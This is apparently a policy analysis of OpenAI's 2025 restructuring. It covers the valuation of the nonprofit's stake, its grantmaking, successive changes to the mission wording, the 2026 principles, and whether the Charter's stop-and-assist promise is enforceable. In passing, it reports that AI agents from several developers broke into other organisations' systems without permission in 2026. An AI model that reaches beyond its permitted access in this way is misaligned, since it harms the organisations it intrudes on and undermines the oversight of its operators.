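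But a sale at the current price leaves out the chance that OpenAI would later be worth much more, which gave the old claim most of its value. Zvi's figure is easier to defend if you expect AGI soon and think OpenAI will profit from it. OpenAI's leaders have said they expect AGI soon, so it is awkward for them to argue that the nonprofit's claim on enormous profits was worth little. In *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, the journalist Garrison Lovely called the deal "an enormous loss on the profit caps" and said the additional equity only slightly mitigated it.

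OpenAI's best defence is that the nonprofit can get money sooner. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Shares can be sold or borrowed against years before the company earns a profit, whereas the old claim might have paid nothing until the most dangerous period was over. Charities that want to prepare society for AGI need money beforehand, so a smaller sum now could do more good than a larger one later. This argument depends on the nonprofit spending the money early.

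Four sets of undisclosed figures prevent a firm answer:

- the caps of each group of investors, especially those of 2024 and 2025;
- the exact rules for raising the caps and for the order of payment;
- the number of shares under the warrant and their set price;
- the profits that OpenAI projected when it negotiated the exchange.

Not For Private Gain proposed using those projections, which OpenAI had shown investors, as the test. It said that a stake and warrant that together matched the old claim's expected value under the projections would be welcome, but that this was unlikely.

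### Who checked the price

Delaware did the more visible work. Analysts from Moelis and lawyers from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman supported Owen Lefkon, the state's fraud and consumer protection director, in talks with OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). A spokesperson for Attorney General Kathy Jennings told the newspaper that the state seldom intervenes at this level and that when it does, the case usually involves a nonprofit hospital, so her office had little experience pricing a claim like this one.

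None of the eight commitments that the Delaware Department of Justice announced concerns the size of the stake or the terms of the warrant. Moelis's involvement is good evidence that someone independent examined the numbers, but the public cannot tell from it what range of values Moelis considered fair, or where in that range 26% fell.

California Attorney General Bonta based his promise not to object on OpenAI's representations, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit (¶22). The word "or" sets a low standard, because a price can be reasonable without being fair. In the agreement's last paragraph, Bonta states that he is "expressly and solely relying" on information that OpenAI has asserted to be true (¶28).

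The clause makes OpenAI, which wanted the deal approved, responsible for the accuracy of the information. It does not mean that Bonta's office accepted OpenAI's word without checking, since lawyers write such clauses to protect the party relying on the information, and the agreement also mentions his own advisers.

OpenAI says that independent financial advisers also counselled the nonprofit's directors, who approved the terms unanimously. All of them except Kolter were also about to become directors of the company, whose other shareholders would benefit from a lower price for the nonprofit's claim. That makes it more important both to get independent advice and to publish it.

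Critics object most to this secrecy. Campaigners asked for a proper valuation in April 2025, but neither attorney general published one when the deal closed. In July 2026 Orson Aguilar and Bracy still listed a "valuation problem" among the issues they wanted the US securities regulator to examine before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Some secrecy was justified while OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft and SoftBank. It is harder to justify now, because the old caps no longer exist and disclosing them would reveal little of commercial value.

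### What the nonprofit has done with the money

The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. In September it invited community organisations to apply to its $50 million People-First AI Fund. The following month Taylor announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", which covers practical technical work to reduce the risks of AI, but he gave no timetable.

In 2025 the nonprofit awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year (Not For Private Gain, 2026). It made its first full-time hires that same month, nearly five months after the restructuring. Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of health research, now leads its work on life sciences, and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads AI resilience. These hires are separate from any staff for overseeing the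 company. The nonprofit still had no chief executive in September 2026.

Spending has since accelerated. By early December the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars, according to ITHome. It has therefore met the March target about four months early in commitments, though not yet in payments.

These are large sums for a charity that had almost no grantmaking staff a year earlier, but they are small relative to its assets. US law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, but the nonprofit is legally a public charity, so the rule does not apply to it. Not For Private Gain valued the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, and 5% of that is about $10 billion, ten times the March plan. At $1 billion a year, the nonprofit would need 25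 years to fulfil its $25 billion pledge.

OpenAI presents this as an early stage. Taylor wrote in September 2025 that the first grants were "just the beginning" and that the restructuring would make much more possible. There is a reasonable case for starting slowly, since a charity that tried to give away $10 billion in its first year would probably waste much of it. Even a private foundation has until the end of the following year to meet its 5% payout requirement. The nonprofit's wealth is also almost entirely in shares of an unlisted company, which are harder to sell than listed ones.

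That last difficulty is real, but it doesn't rule out a sale, because OpenAI has arranged private sales of its shares before. Aguilar and Bracy point out that the nonprofit would also keep its power to appoint directors, since that power comes from the Class N shares. However, the nonprofit would give up some of the votes it can use to protect directors from removal by other shareholders.

The case for waiting is also much stronger for health than for resilience. If the shares keep rising, the nonprofit can fund more medical research by waiting. But money for resilience loses much of its value if it arrives after the AI systems it is meant to prepare people for. Not For Private Gain noted that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. On that forecast, most of the $25 billion would arrive too late to help people prepare.

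The campaign also asked whether the grants might serve the company's interests. For example, the nonprofit could avoid funding research that exposed dangers in OpenAI's models, or pay to train workers to use ChatGPT. The second People-First AI Fund partly addresses this concern. It gave 163 organisations $50 million in unrestricted grants in October 2026 and let them choose any AI tool or none, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

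RAISE US, a charity that helps American workers adapt to AI, is a less reassuring example. OpenAI's nonprofit became a founding partner in June 2026, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute company money. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid, the nonprofit's grant saved the company's shareholders money and added nothing to the total spent on the public.

A much larger sum could depend on OpenAI's proposal that AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. OpenAI has not said whether its own stake would come from new shares or from existing holdings, including the nonprofit's. If the nonprofit supplied the full 5%, it would lose almost a fifth of its shares, worth nearly $40 billion, and the other shareholders would give up nothing.

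## Has OpenAI's mission changed?

The nonprofit's directors must use its money and its powers over the company to advance its mission, so a change in the mission could change what they are supposed to do. OpenAI now says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, a sentence that dates from its 2018 Charter. It has also worded its mission in other ways, and has dropped several promises that once accompanied it. OpenAI drew the most criticism for removing the word "safely" from a tax form, but that change had little direct legal effect. Its retreat from open research went further, because it also removed a promise from its certificate of incorporation.

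### Which text binds OpenAI

OpenAI has stated its aims in its certificate of incorporation, its annual tax returns and the principles on its website. Critics often treat a change in one of these as a change in all of them.

Only the certificate of incorporation defines the purpose that the nonprofit's directors must serve. The original version committed the nonprofit to funding AI research and development for the public benefit. An amended certificate of 23 April 2020, quoted in Not For Private Gain's open letter, gives the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and keeps the ban on private gain. In its agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI accepted that the board must carry out the nonprofit's charitable purpose "in accordance with its Certificate of Incorporation" (¶6). The company's own certificate states the same mission.

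US charities also describe their mission or main activities to the IRS each year. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) notes that the IRS can use this description to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption, so it is useful evidence of what OpenAI thinks it is doing. But the description doesn't set the directors' duties, and OpenAI can change it without anyone's approval.

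OpenAI's published principles describe how it intends to pursue its mission. The Charter gained some legal weight in 2025, when Delaware's attorney general required the company to use the Charter's principles. No such requirement covers the five principles Altman published in 2026.

### Six versions in nine tax returns

OpenAI's tax returns for 2016 to 2024 contain six versions of its mission statement. The table lists the main changes. Willison collected the texts, and *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reprinted them.

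| Tax year | Words removed | Words added |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" | None |
| 2020 | "as a whole", after "humanity" | None of substance |
| 2021 | "help the world build safe AI technology" | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence"; "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 | None of substance | "safely" |
| 2024 | "safely"; "safe AI technology"; "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; the aim of spreading benefits "widely and evenly" | The Charter's wording of the mission, with "ensure" and "all of humanity" |

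The promise to share plans and capabilities went first. OpenAI had made the same promise to California when it registered there in August 2017.

The phrase about financial return lasted much longer, appearing in five tax returns for years in which OpenAI had investors. OpenAI could defend it by pointing out that the nonprofit controlled the business and had warned investors they might earn nothing. By 2019, however, OpenAI was also telling the public that it needed billions of dollars and could not raise them as a charity. Public Citizen (2024) quoted the phrase from the California registration when it urged Bonta to investigate whether he should seek the nonprofit's dissolution. OpenAI's current statement omits the phrase, so critics have less to cite against the company, although the certificate's ban on private gain still applies.

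The return for 2024 also left out the aim of spreading AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. The words "all of humanity" still cover "widely" but not "evenly". OpenAI could plausibly claim to have benefited everyone even if a few people received most of the gains, which the profit cap was supposed to prevent.

### What the loss of "safely" means

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the new wording after the 2024 return became public in November 2025. In an article republished by The Fletcher School, he wrote that OpenAI was "making its profits a higher priority than the safety of its products". He criticized the nonprofit's board for apparently abandoning its mission of safety, and both attorneys general for letting it do so.

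OpenAI says its goal has stayed the same. When it announced the restructuring, before the return became public, it wrote that it had "rephrased" its mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", according to Gioino. In October 2025 Taylor described OpenAI as a nonprofit dedicated to "that same mission". OpenAI's website still lists safety among the mission's requirements.

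One point in OpenAI's favour is that the wording of the new sentence predates the restructuring. The same words had been in the Charter for seven years and in the certificate for five. OpenAI added "safely" only in its return for 2022 and removed it two years later, contrary to Gioino's claim that the word was in every earlier filing.

Ebrahim still has a good point, because every earlier version mentioned "safe AI technology" and the 2024 version doesn't mention safety at all. OpenAI's explanation covers where the new sentence came from, but not why the company gave the IRS a different mission for years after amending its certificate, or why it brought the two into line just as it was completing a deal with investors.

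The deletion did not change the directors' legal duty, which comes from the certificate. The purpose stated there also implies some concern for safety, because an AGI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice took this view when it approved the restructuring. It described the mission as one pursued partly through "the safe development and distribution" of AGI and called it a "public safety mission". Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, so OpenAI would find it awkward to tell her, or a successor, that safety is not part of its purpose.

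If the dispute reached a court, the judge would begin with the certificate. Not For Private Gain explained that Delaware courts apply the certificate's plain meaning and consider outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous. California courts admit such evidence somewhat more readily. OpenAI cannot remove the Charter or its old tax returns from the record, and a judge who found "benefits all of humanity" ambiguous could look at them, including the returns that contain the word "safely".

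The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release and the mission-only rule also protect the public more than the word "safely" on a tax form did. Ebrahim acknowledged both but argued that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it.

His objection applies even to the mission-only rule. Under that rule, directors can't weigh profit against danger, but they still decide how much danger the mission allows. Suppose a model would speed up medical research but also make serious cyberattacks easier. Directors could approve it in good faith if they expected humanity to gain on balance. If the mission required AGI to benefit humanity *safely*, an attorney general could more easily argue that large benefits do not excuse a serious risk.

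Before the restructuring closed, Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* proposed, as a remedy, that the company's certificate define what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. The attorneys general announced no such definition. They obtained strong rules on who decides about safety and which interests those decision-makers may consider, but not on how safe a model has to be.

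### The five principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles under its chief executive's name. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeated the mission in its usual form and listed five principles:

- **Democratization:** OpenAI will resist the concentration of power, and democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, should settle the most important questions about AI.
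- **Empowerment:** People should have wide freedom to use AI for their own goals, with limits to prevent harm.
- **Universal prosperity:** Everyone should be able to have an excellent life, which may require new economic models and will require a great deal of computing infrastructure.
- **Resilience:** OpenAI will work with governments, other companies and society on new risks, such as AI that makes it easier to create a pathogen.
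- **Adaptability:** OpenAI will change its positions as it learns more, and will be open about when, how and why it does so.

The term "AGI" appears 12 times in the Charter but only twice in Altman's text, which is longer. In 2018 OpenAI wrote about AGI as a future event that it had to prepare for. Altman wrote mainly about a series of increasingly capable systems that people would already be using, and said society had to adjust to each in turn. The change may simply reflect experience, since OpenAI had no mass-market product in 2018. But the Charter's promises about AGI are weaker if OpenAI no longer treats its arrival as a distinct moment.

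On safety, the Charter focused on what OpenAI itself would do, including research to make AGI safe and a promise to stop competing in certain circumstances. Altman put more weight on society's defences, though he said OpenAI must also make its systems safe. He left out the stop-and-assist commitment, but expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He did not say what would trigger such a period or promise that OpenAI would give way to anyone.

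Altman was more emphatic than the Charter about power. OpenAI had promised in 2018 to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", while Altman presented a choice between a future controlled by a handful of companies and one in which people hold power widely. His main remedy was to give as many people as possible access to AI. Access helps people who would otherwise go without, but a company that supplies AI to a billion people can still decide what they may do with it, what they pay and when the service changes. The Charter dealt more directly with OpenAI's own temptations. It included a duty to humanity and a promise to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders, neither of which is among the five principles.

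The new principles also suit OpenAI's business. Altman used the principle of universal prosperity to explain why OpenAI was buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was relatively small. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) suggested that the stand against concentrated power could be a reaction to political pressure and the prospect of regulation. The principles may still be sincere, but following them would show this only if OpenAI had to give something up, and Altman named no case in which it would give up revenue or market share to keep power dispersed.

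Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, treated the text as an update that superseded the Charter. OpenAI did not present it that way. Altman did not mention or withdraw the Charter, and the company could not abandon it without breaking its commitments to the two attorneys general. But OpenAI has begun to use the new principles where it might once have used the Charter. In its June 2026 policy agenda, it describes its work as "guided by five core principles" and does not refer to the Charter (OpenAI (2026)).

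OpenAI has two sets of principles, the Charter and Altman's own list, and has not explained which prevails if they conflict. That fits poorly with Altman's promise to be transparent about changes, since the move from the Charter to his list was the most obvious change.

### From open research to wide access

OpenAI's 2015 announcement and certificate of incorporation left it wide discretion over openness. OpenAI made a firmer promise in its 2016 application for tax exemption, that it "will regularly release its research results on its website" (Beaty, 2024).

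OpenAI's founders expected early on that they would share less later. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI published in 2024, Sutskever told Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. OpenAI made that expectation public in its 2018 Charter, citing safety and security but no commercial reasons.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared misuse. It then released the model in stages, finishing in November. In 2020 it offered the more powerful GPT-3 as a paid service instead of releasing the model, saying that the revenue would fund its research and that a service made it easier to stop misuse. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

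OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy, so it is hard to measure how much each contributed. Altman's later comments on GPT-2 are weak evidence that safety was not the only reason. In April 2026 he called the worry about the model "misplaced" in retrospect. If safety had been the only reason for secrecy, learning that an early fear was exaggerated should have led OpenAI to publish more about later models of similar risk. Instead, Altman credited the episode with teaching OpenAI "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing systems in steps and learning from how people use them, which requires customers but not publication.

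This does not make the safety argument a pretext. Later models can do far more harm than GPT-2, and nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. But safety is a much stronger reason to withhold dangerous models than to withhold general facts about how OpenAI trained them, which competitors would also like to know.

OpenAI has partly returned to releasing models openly. In May 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to "open source very capable models" (OpenAI), and that August it released two language models whose weights anyone could download, its first since GPT-2. It still keeps the weights of its most advanced models private. In the 2026 principles, Altman promised broad access to AI but made no promise to publish research or release models. Access lets people use a system on OpenAI's terms, but they would need the weights and the research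 to inspect it, change it and run it without OpenAI's permission.

OpenAI also removed the legal basis for objecting. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from Musk's trial, a lawyer for OpenAI told the jury that OpenAI had publicly amended its certificate to take out the "open source" mission. KTVU dated the change to 2022, although Not For Private Gain quotes an amended purpose from April 2020. The promise was weak, but it was the only commitment to openness in a text that bound the directors.

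### Ensuring that AGI goes well and building it

Few critics mentioned what may be the most consequential change in the tax returns. Through 2020, OpenAI wrote in its returns that it wanted to help the world build safe AI. From 2021 to 2023, it said its mission was to build the technology itself. Its website in 2023 likewise gave the mission as "to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is safe and benefits all of humanity". Despite its omissions, the 2024 return went back to "ensure", the verb used in the Charter and the certificate.

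Building AGI and ensuring that it has a good outcome can require opposite decisions. Suppose OpenAI's researchers want to pause training for a year to solve a safety problem, and a competitor would take the lead in the meantime. The pause would threaten a mission to build AGI. But if the mission is to ensure a good outcome, the directors have to ask whether the world would be worse off with the competitor ahead, and whether OpenAI could do more good by sharing its safety research or supporting regulation. The pause might then be the best way to serve the mission, even if OpenAI never caught up.

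OpenAI has a reasonable argument for building AGI, and even Not For Private Gain accepted that the organisation that builds it is best placed to make it safe. But on this argument, building AGI is a means to making it safe, and the directors should give it up if it stops serving that purpose. The campaign argued that OpenAI's appeals to competition assume humanity would be better off if OpenAI won. As evidence against that assumption, it cited reports of rushed safety tests and a broken promise to give 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on AGI safety. It urged the attorneys general to ask whether OpenAI really believed that humanity's interests were in jeopardy if another company built AGI first, and why.

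OpenAI's current plans are mostly about building. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) listed three main goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They expected that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They also supported an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when safety required it, which fits the aim of ensuring a good outcome better than the aim of building AGI first. OpenAI could build its automated researcher and personal AGI and still fail in its mission if the systems proved unsafe, or fulfil the mission without building either if it helped another developer build AGI well.

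## Would OpenAI still have to stop competing and assist another project near AGI?

OpenAI has not withdrawn the stop-and-assist commitment. It was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026, after OpenAI had agreed with two attorneys general that the company would use the Charter's principles. But the conditions are so loose that directors could almost always find an honest reason to think a rival had not met them. A court is very unlikely to order OpenAI to help a competitor. An attorney general could more realistically ask whether the directors have ever considered doing so.

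### What the promise requires

A developer that is falling behind is tempted to skip safety work to catch up, and the leader then feels unable to slow down. If the second-place developer stops competing and helps, the leader has time to be careful. Helping makes sense only if the leader would use that time well, so OpenAI limited its promise to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do".

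OpenAI defined neither "value-aligned" nor "safety-conscious." A value-aligned project might be one that shares OpenAI's mission, or just one outside a dictatorship's control. A strict reader could exclude any company that lets investors earn unlimited returns from AGI, but OpenAI has also allowed this since October 2025. "Safety-conscious" could mean that the rival meets some fixed standard, or only that it is more careful than OpenAI. The second reading suits the commitment's purpose better, because the public gains whenever the more careful developer gets extra time.

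OpenAI wrote that a "typical" trigger for "comes close" "might be" that the rival was more likely than not to succeed within two years. That wording leaves OpenAI free to choose another threshold. It is also unclear whether success means building AGI within two years, or building it within two years *and* before OpenAI. The table shows how much this matters. The percentages in the first two columns are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two developers' chances are independent and steady over the period.

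| Rival's chance of AGI within two years | OpenAI's chance | Chance that the rival gets there first within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 40% |
| 60% | 40% | 49% |
| 70% | 40% | 58% |

The rival meets the condition in every row if it only has to be likely to build AGI, but only in the last row if it has to be likely to build it first. Another strong competitor would further lower the rival's chance of being first. On the stricter reading, OpenAI could therefore keep competing throughout a close race, which is what it said it was worried about. The looser reading fits that concern better, but the phrase "before we do" supports the stricter one.

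OpenAI also did not say who would judge any of this. By default, the company's directors would, advised by executives whose jobs and shares depend on the answer. The nonprofit could replace those directors, and its Safety and Security Committee could halt OpenAI's own releases, but no published term lets the committee order the company to help anyone. The expert panel in the 2025 agreement with Microsoft is meant to check OpenAI's declarations of AGI, not a rival's progress. Whoever decided would also need good information about the rival, which would be hard to get because developers keep their most advanced models secret.

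The word "assist" covers very different kinds of help, which OpenAI left to "case-by-case agreements":

| Form of help | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Testing the rival's models and sharing safety research | The rival has to give access |
| Pausing work on more capable models | Other competitors may carry on |
| Lending computing power | OpenAI needs it for customers and has cloud contracts to pay for |
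| Handing over research and staff | Employees may refuse to move |
| Merging | The nonprofit must approve, California must have 21 days' notice, and competition authorities may object |

It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have to stop selling ChatGPT. It could argue that the promise concerns the race to AGI, and that it could keep selling existing models if it stopped training better ones. This narrower promise would be much easier to keep, and the revenue could pay for the assistance. But OpenAI would have to show that its products no longer added to the pressure on the leading project.

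### Whether OpenAI deleted the promise in 2026

Altman published five new principles in April 2026 that left out the commitment, but OpenAI had not taken down the Charter, which contains it. Willison checked the Charter's history the next day and found the text unchanged since at least March 2019. Desmarais's article correctly explained that the new principles omitted the promise, but its heading overstated the change by saying that OpenAI "will no longer step aside".

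OpenAI did not revoke this promise by leaving it out of a later list of principles, since both lists can apply at once. But an executive who wanted OpenAI to take the promise seriously would probably have included it. The omission is better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders planned to do than of what OpenAI had formally agreed to.

### What the attorneys general could enforce

Paragraph 4 of the agreement with the California Attorney General commits the company to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The clearest duty here is to publish the Charter, and Bonta could easily check that. He could also argue that "will use" is a promise to act on the principles. OpenAI could reply that the phrase only explains what the Charter is, and that a company can use principles as a guide without carrying out every sentence.

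Another weakness of the paragraph is that it identifies the Charter by its web address, with no copy attached and no date. For the nonprofit's mission, by contrast, the agreement refers to the wording in force at the restructuring. If OpenAI edited the web page, it could claim that it was still publishing the Charter "as published" there. Bonta would have the better argument, since both sides knew in October 2025 what the page contained and the promise would mean little if OpenAI could rewrite it alone. But OpenAI doesn't have to warn him of an edit, because changes to the Charter are not among the changes that require 21 days' notice. They are also not among those that require the nonprofit's written approval.

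Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings made her consent conditional on use of the Charter's principles. The campaign Not For Private Gain reported that a lawyer in her office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". This would make it harder for OpenAI to describe the Charter as a historical document. The campaign concluded that OpenAI had recommitted itself to stopping and assisting, but that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't.

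If the commitment were in the certificate, an attorney general or the nonprofit could ask a court to decide whether a rival qualified. As things stand, an attorney general would have to show that OpenAI had broken an agreement to use some principles, one of which depends on future contracts with an unnamed company. Courts rarely enforce an agreement to agree, and a judge could not know how many chips or engineers OpenAI owed its rival.

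The mission-only rule, which is in the certificate, partly makes up for this. OpenAI made the promise for the sake of safety, so the rule arguably covers a decision on whether to stop competing. On that view, the directors could not keep competing to save the investors from ruin. They could still keep competing because they believed it would make humanity safer, and that belief would be hard to disprove in court. Directors who wanted to stop could cite the same rule if shareholders sued.

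### When the promise has come up

The promise first caused a serious dispute during the negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the "merge and assist" clause at the top, according to reporting by The New Yorker quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing in June, Amodei discovered a term that let Microsoft block mergers. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He confronted Altman, who denied that the term existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman has said he does not remember this.

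Tech Brew, summarising the same reporting, attributes the account to Amodei's notes. He now runs a competitor, so he has a reason to tell it this way, but documents from Musk's lawsuit confirm that Microsoft received a veto. His figure of 80% is an exaggeration, because Microsoft could block a merger but not every other way of assisting a rival. Amodei had fought harder for the promise than any other employee. In 2020 he left with several colleagues to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and became the company most likely to benefit from the promise.

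OpenAI came closest to combining with a rival in November 2023, just after its board dismissed Altman. The directors approached Amodei about merging with Anthropic as part of an effort to persuade him to become OpenAI's chief executive, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone*. He turned down both proposals, according to a Reuters report cited in *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 新智元.

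Neither account connects the approach with the Charter. The directors urgently needed a chief executive, and there is no sign that they thought Anthropic was about to build AGI. Still, the merger would have been much like what the Charter describes, because it would have put OpenAI's staff and computing power under the leader of a rival known for its concern with safety. It failed at the first step because Anthropic declined, and OpenAI cannot make another company accept its help.

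In June 2025, Altman wrote of artificial superintelligence that "the takeoff has started". The New Yorker observed that, under the Charter, this was arguably the moment when OpenAI might stop competing and start working with others. Altman did not draw that conclusion and predicted that "we'll all get better stuff".

By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's leaders were talking about slowing down, but not about giving way to another project. In September, after AI agents from several developers had broken into other organisations' systems, Altman told Fortune that he expected a pact with other AI companies (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). He said the companies could not let egos or the pursuit of profit stop them. He also doubted that OpenAI could push capabilities much further without progress on monitoring and alignment, the work of making AI systems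 follow human intentions.

Under a pact of this kind, every company would slow down and keep its relative position, whereas the Charter's promise applies only to OpenAI. The pact would require less of OpenAI and might do more good, since the other companies could keep racing if OpenAI alone withdrew. But if some competitors refused to join, OpenAI would again have to decide when to stop competing, which it tried to settle in the 2018 Charter.

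In October Altman described three proposals to his staff, as reported in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. According to 新智元's summary, they were:

- an international body that would enforce common safety standards, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency;
- a merger of the largest laboratories into one institution, or joint research through it, with new models going to cooperating countries;
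- a race in which the first company with self-improving AI uses its wealth to cut off everyone else's computing power.

Two unnamed sources said that Altman seemed to favour the international body, and he told staff that he disliked the idea of a single winner. The merger would end the race among the laboratories that joined, as the Charter's promise was supposed to. But OpenAI would help found a common institution rather than use its resources to help a competitor. Altman does not propose in either summary that OpenAI simply yield to a safer rival.

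OpenAI and Anthropic had already struggled to agree on a much smaller step, testing each other's AI. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported on the talks, which took place before the summer's cybersecurity incidents. The deal reached the contracts stage and then collapsed, according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. Mutual testing would itself have been a modest form of assistance. It would also have given each company better evidence of how close the other was to AGI and how carefully it worked, which OpenAI would need before applying the Charter's tests.

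### Would Anthropic qualify in December 2026?

Company leaders' forecasts put AGI, or something like it, within the Charter's two-year period, which from now runs to December 2028. Altman had expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. In October 2025 he set a goal of automated AI researchers by March 2028. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "powerful AI", his term for systems that surpass leading experts in most fields, could be as little as one to two years away but might take considerably longer. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer.

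These forecasts make it reasonable to argue that Anthropic is close, but they don't settle the matter, because "could be" one to two years away doesn't mean "probably will be". Leaders of companies that are raising money also have a reason to sound optimistic, though Amodei was using his forecast to argue for a slowdown. Altman's forecasts help OpenAI avoid the promise, because if he expects OpenAI to build AGI first, he doesn't expect a rival to build it "before we do". OpenAI would not have to stand aside as long as it believed it was ahead.

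Outsiders can't easily tell which company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race, citing two consecutive profitable quarters and its preparations for a stock-market listing. Those are signs of commercial success, which may have little to do with which company builds AGI first. OpenAI would want evidence about Anthropic's unreleased models and the speed of its internal research, which Anthropic has good reasons not to share with a competitor.

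Anthropic can fairly claim to be safety-conscious. Amodei has called for slower progress across the industry and, as Oreskovic reported, committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic that same month and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's models had also entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI could reject Anthropic on this record if it demanded a high fixed standard, but it would struggle to do so if Anthropic only had to be more careful than OpenAI. Not For Private Gain considered OpenAI's own incident arguably the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact.

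The companies' values are harder to compare. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models, and OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Department of War, as Desmarais recounted. People at OpenAI could sincerely think Anthropic was wrong to refuse an elected government, while people at Anthropic could think OpenAI had compromised its principles. But if any serious disagreement disqualified a rival, no competitor would qualify, and OpenAI's promise would not commit it to anything. It makes more sense to ask whether Anthropic would use AGI for broad benefit, and OpenAI could seek guarantees of that in their agreement.

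The conditions are arguably met, but not clearly. There is a good case that Anthropic is close enough to AGI and careful enough for OpenAI's directors to discuss the promise seriously. The public evidence that Anthropic will reach AGI first is much weaker. Even if it does lead, Google and others would still be competing, so OpenAI's withdrawal would give Anthropic less extra time than it would in a race between two laboratories.

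### Concentrated power and competition law

Anyone who defends the promise has to explain why fewer AGI developers would be better. If OpenAI put its researchers and computers behind Anthropic, one group of executives would control far more of the world's most powerful technology. In the same Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei himself called AI companies the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments.

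OpenAI's leaders now stress this danger more than the danger of a race. Altman wrote in April 2026 that AGI had a "ring of power" that made people do crazy things, and that the answer was for no one to have the ring. On 30 November he and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of sufficient safeguards required before each new level of capability. Downes (2026), a commentary on the post, called this a fancy way of having no limits at all. If developers accepted such limits, OpenAI could hope to slow the race without having to stop competing and assist the leading project.

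The concern about power is serious, but it does not justify ignoring the promise. A race can also leave one company in charge, and that company would owe its defeated rivals nothing. A negotiated agreement could at least make OpenAI's help conditional on outside inspection, a say for governments, or a share of the profits for the public. OpenAI's bargaining position would be strongest before the rival had won, when it had the most to offer.

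Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. Legal experts cited in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) said that even a coordinated pause could be treated as a restriction of output under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. Two senators introduced a bill in July 2026 to exempt some safety cooperation. In September, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of such exemptions when the companies seeking them also wanted new regulation. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the leading laboratories' plans "a cartel by another name". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the laboratories' request for an exemption a ruse.

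OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, did not expect to need an exemption, pointing out that airlines may share sensitive information for safety. That precedent could cover joint testing or warnings about dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't cover an agreement in which one leading company leaves the market and hands its resources to another. Critics would be especially suspicious if OpenAI received shares or payments in return, since a rival would then be paying it not to compete.

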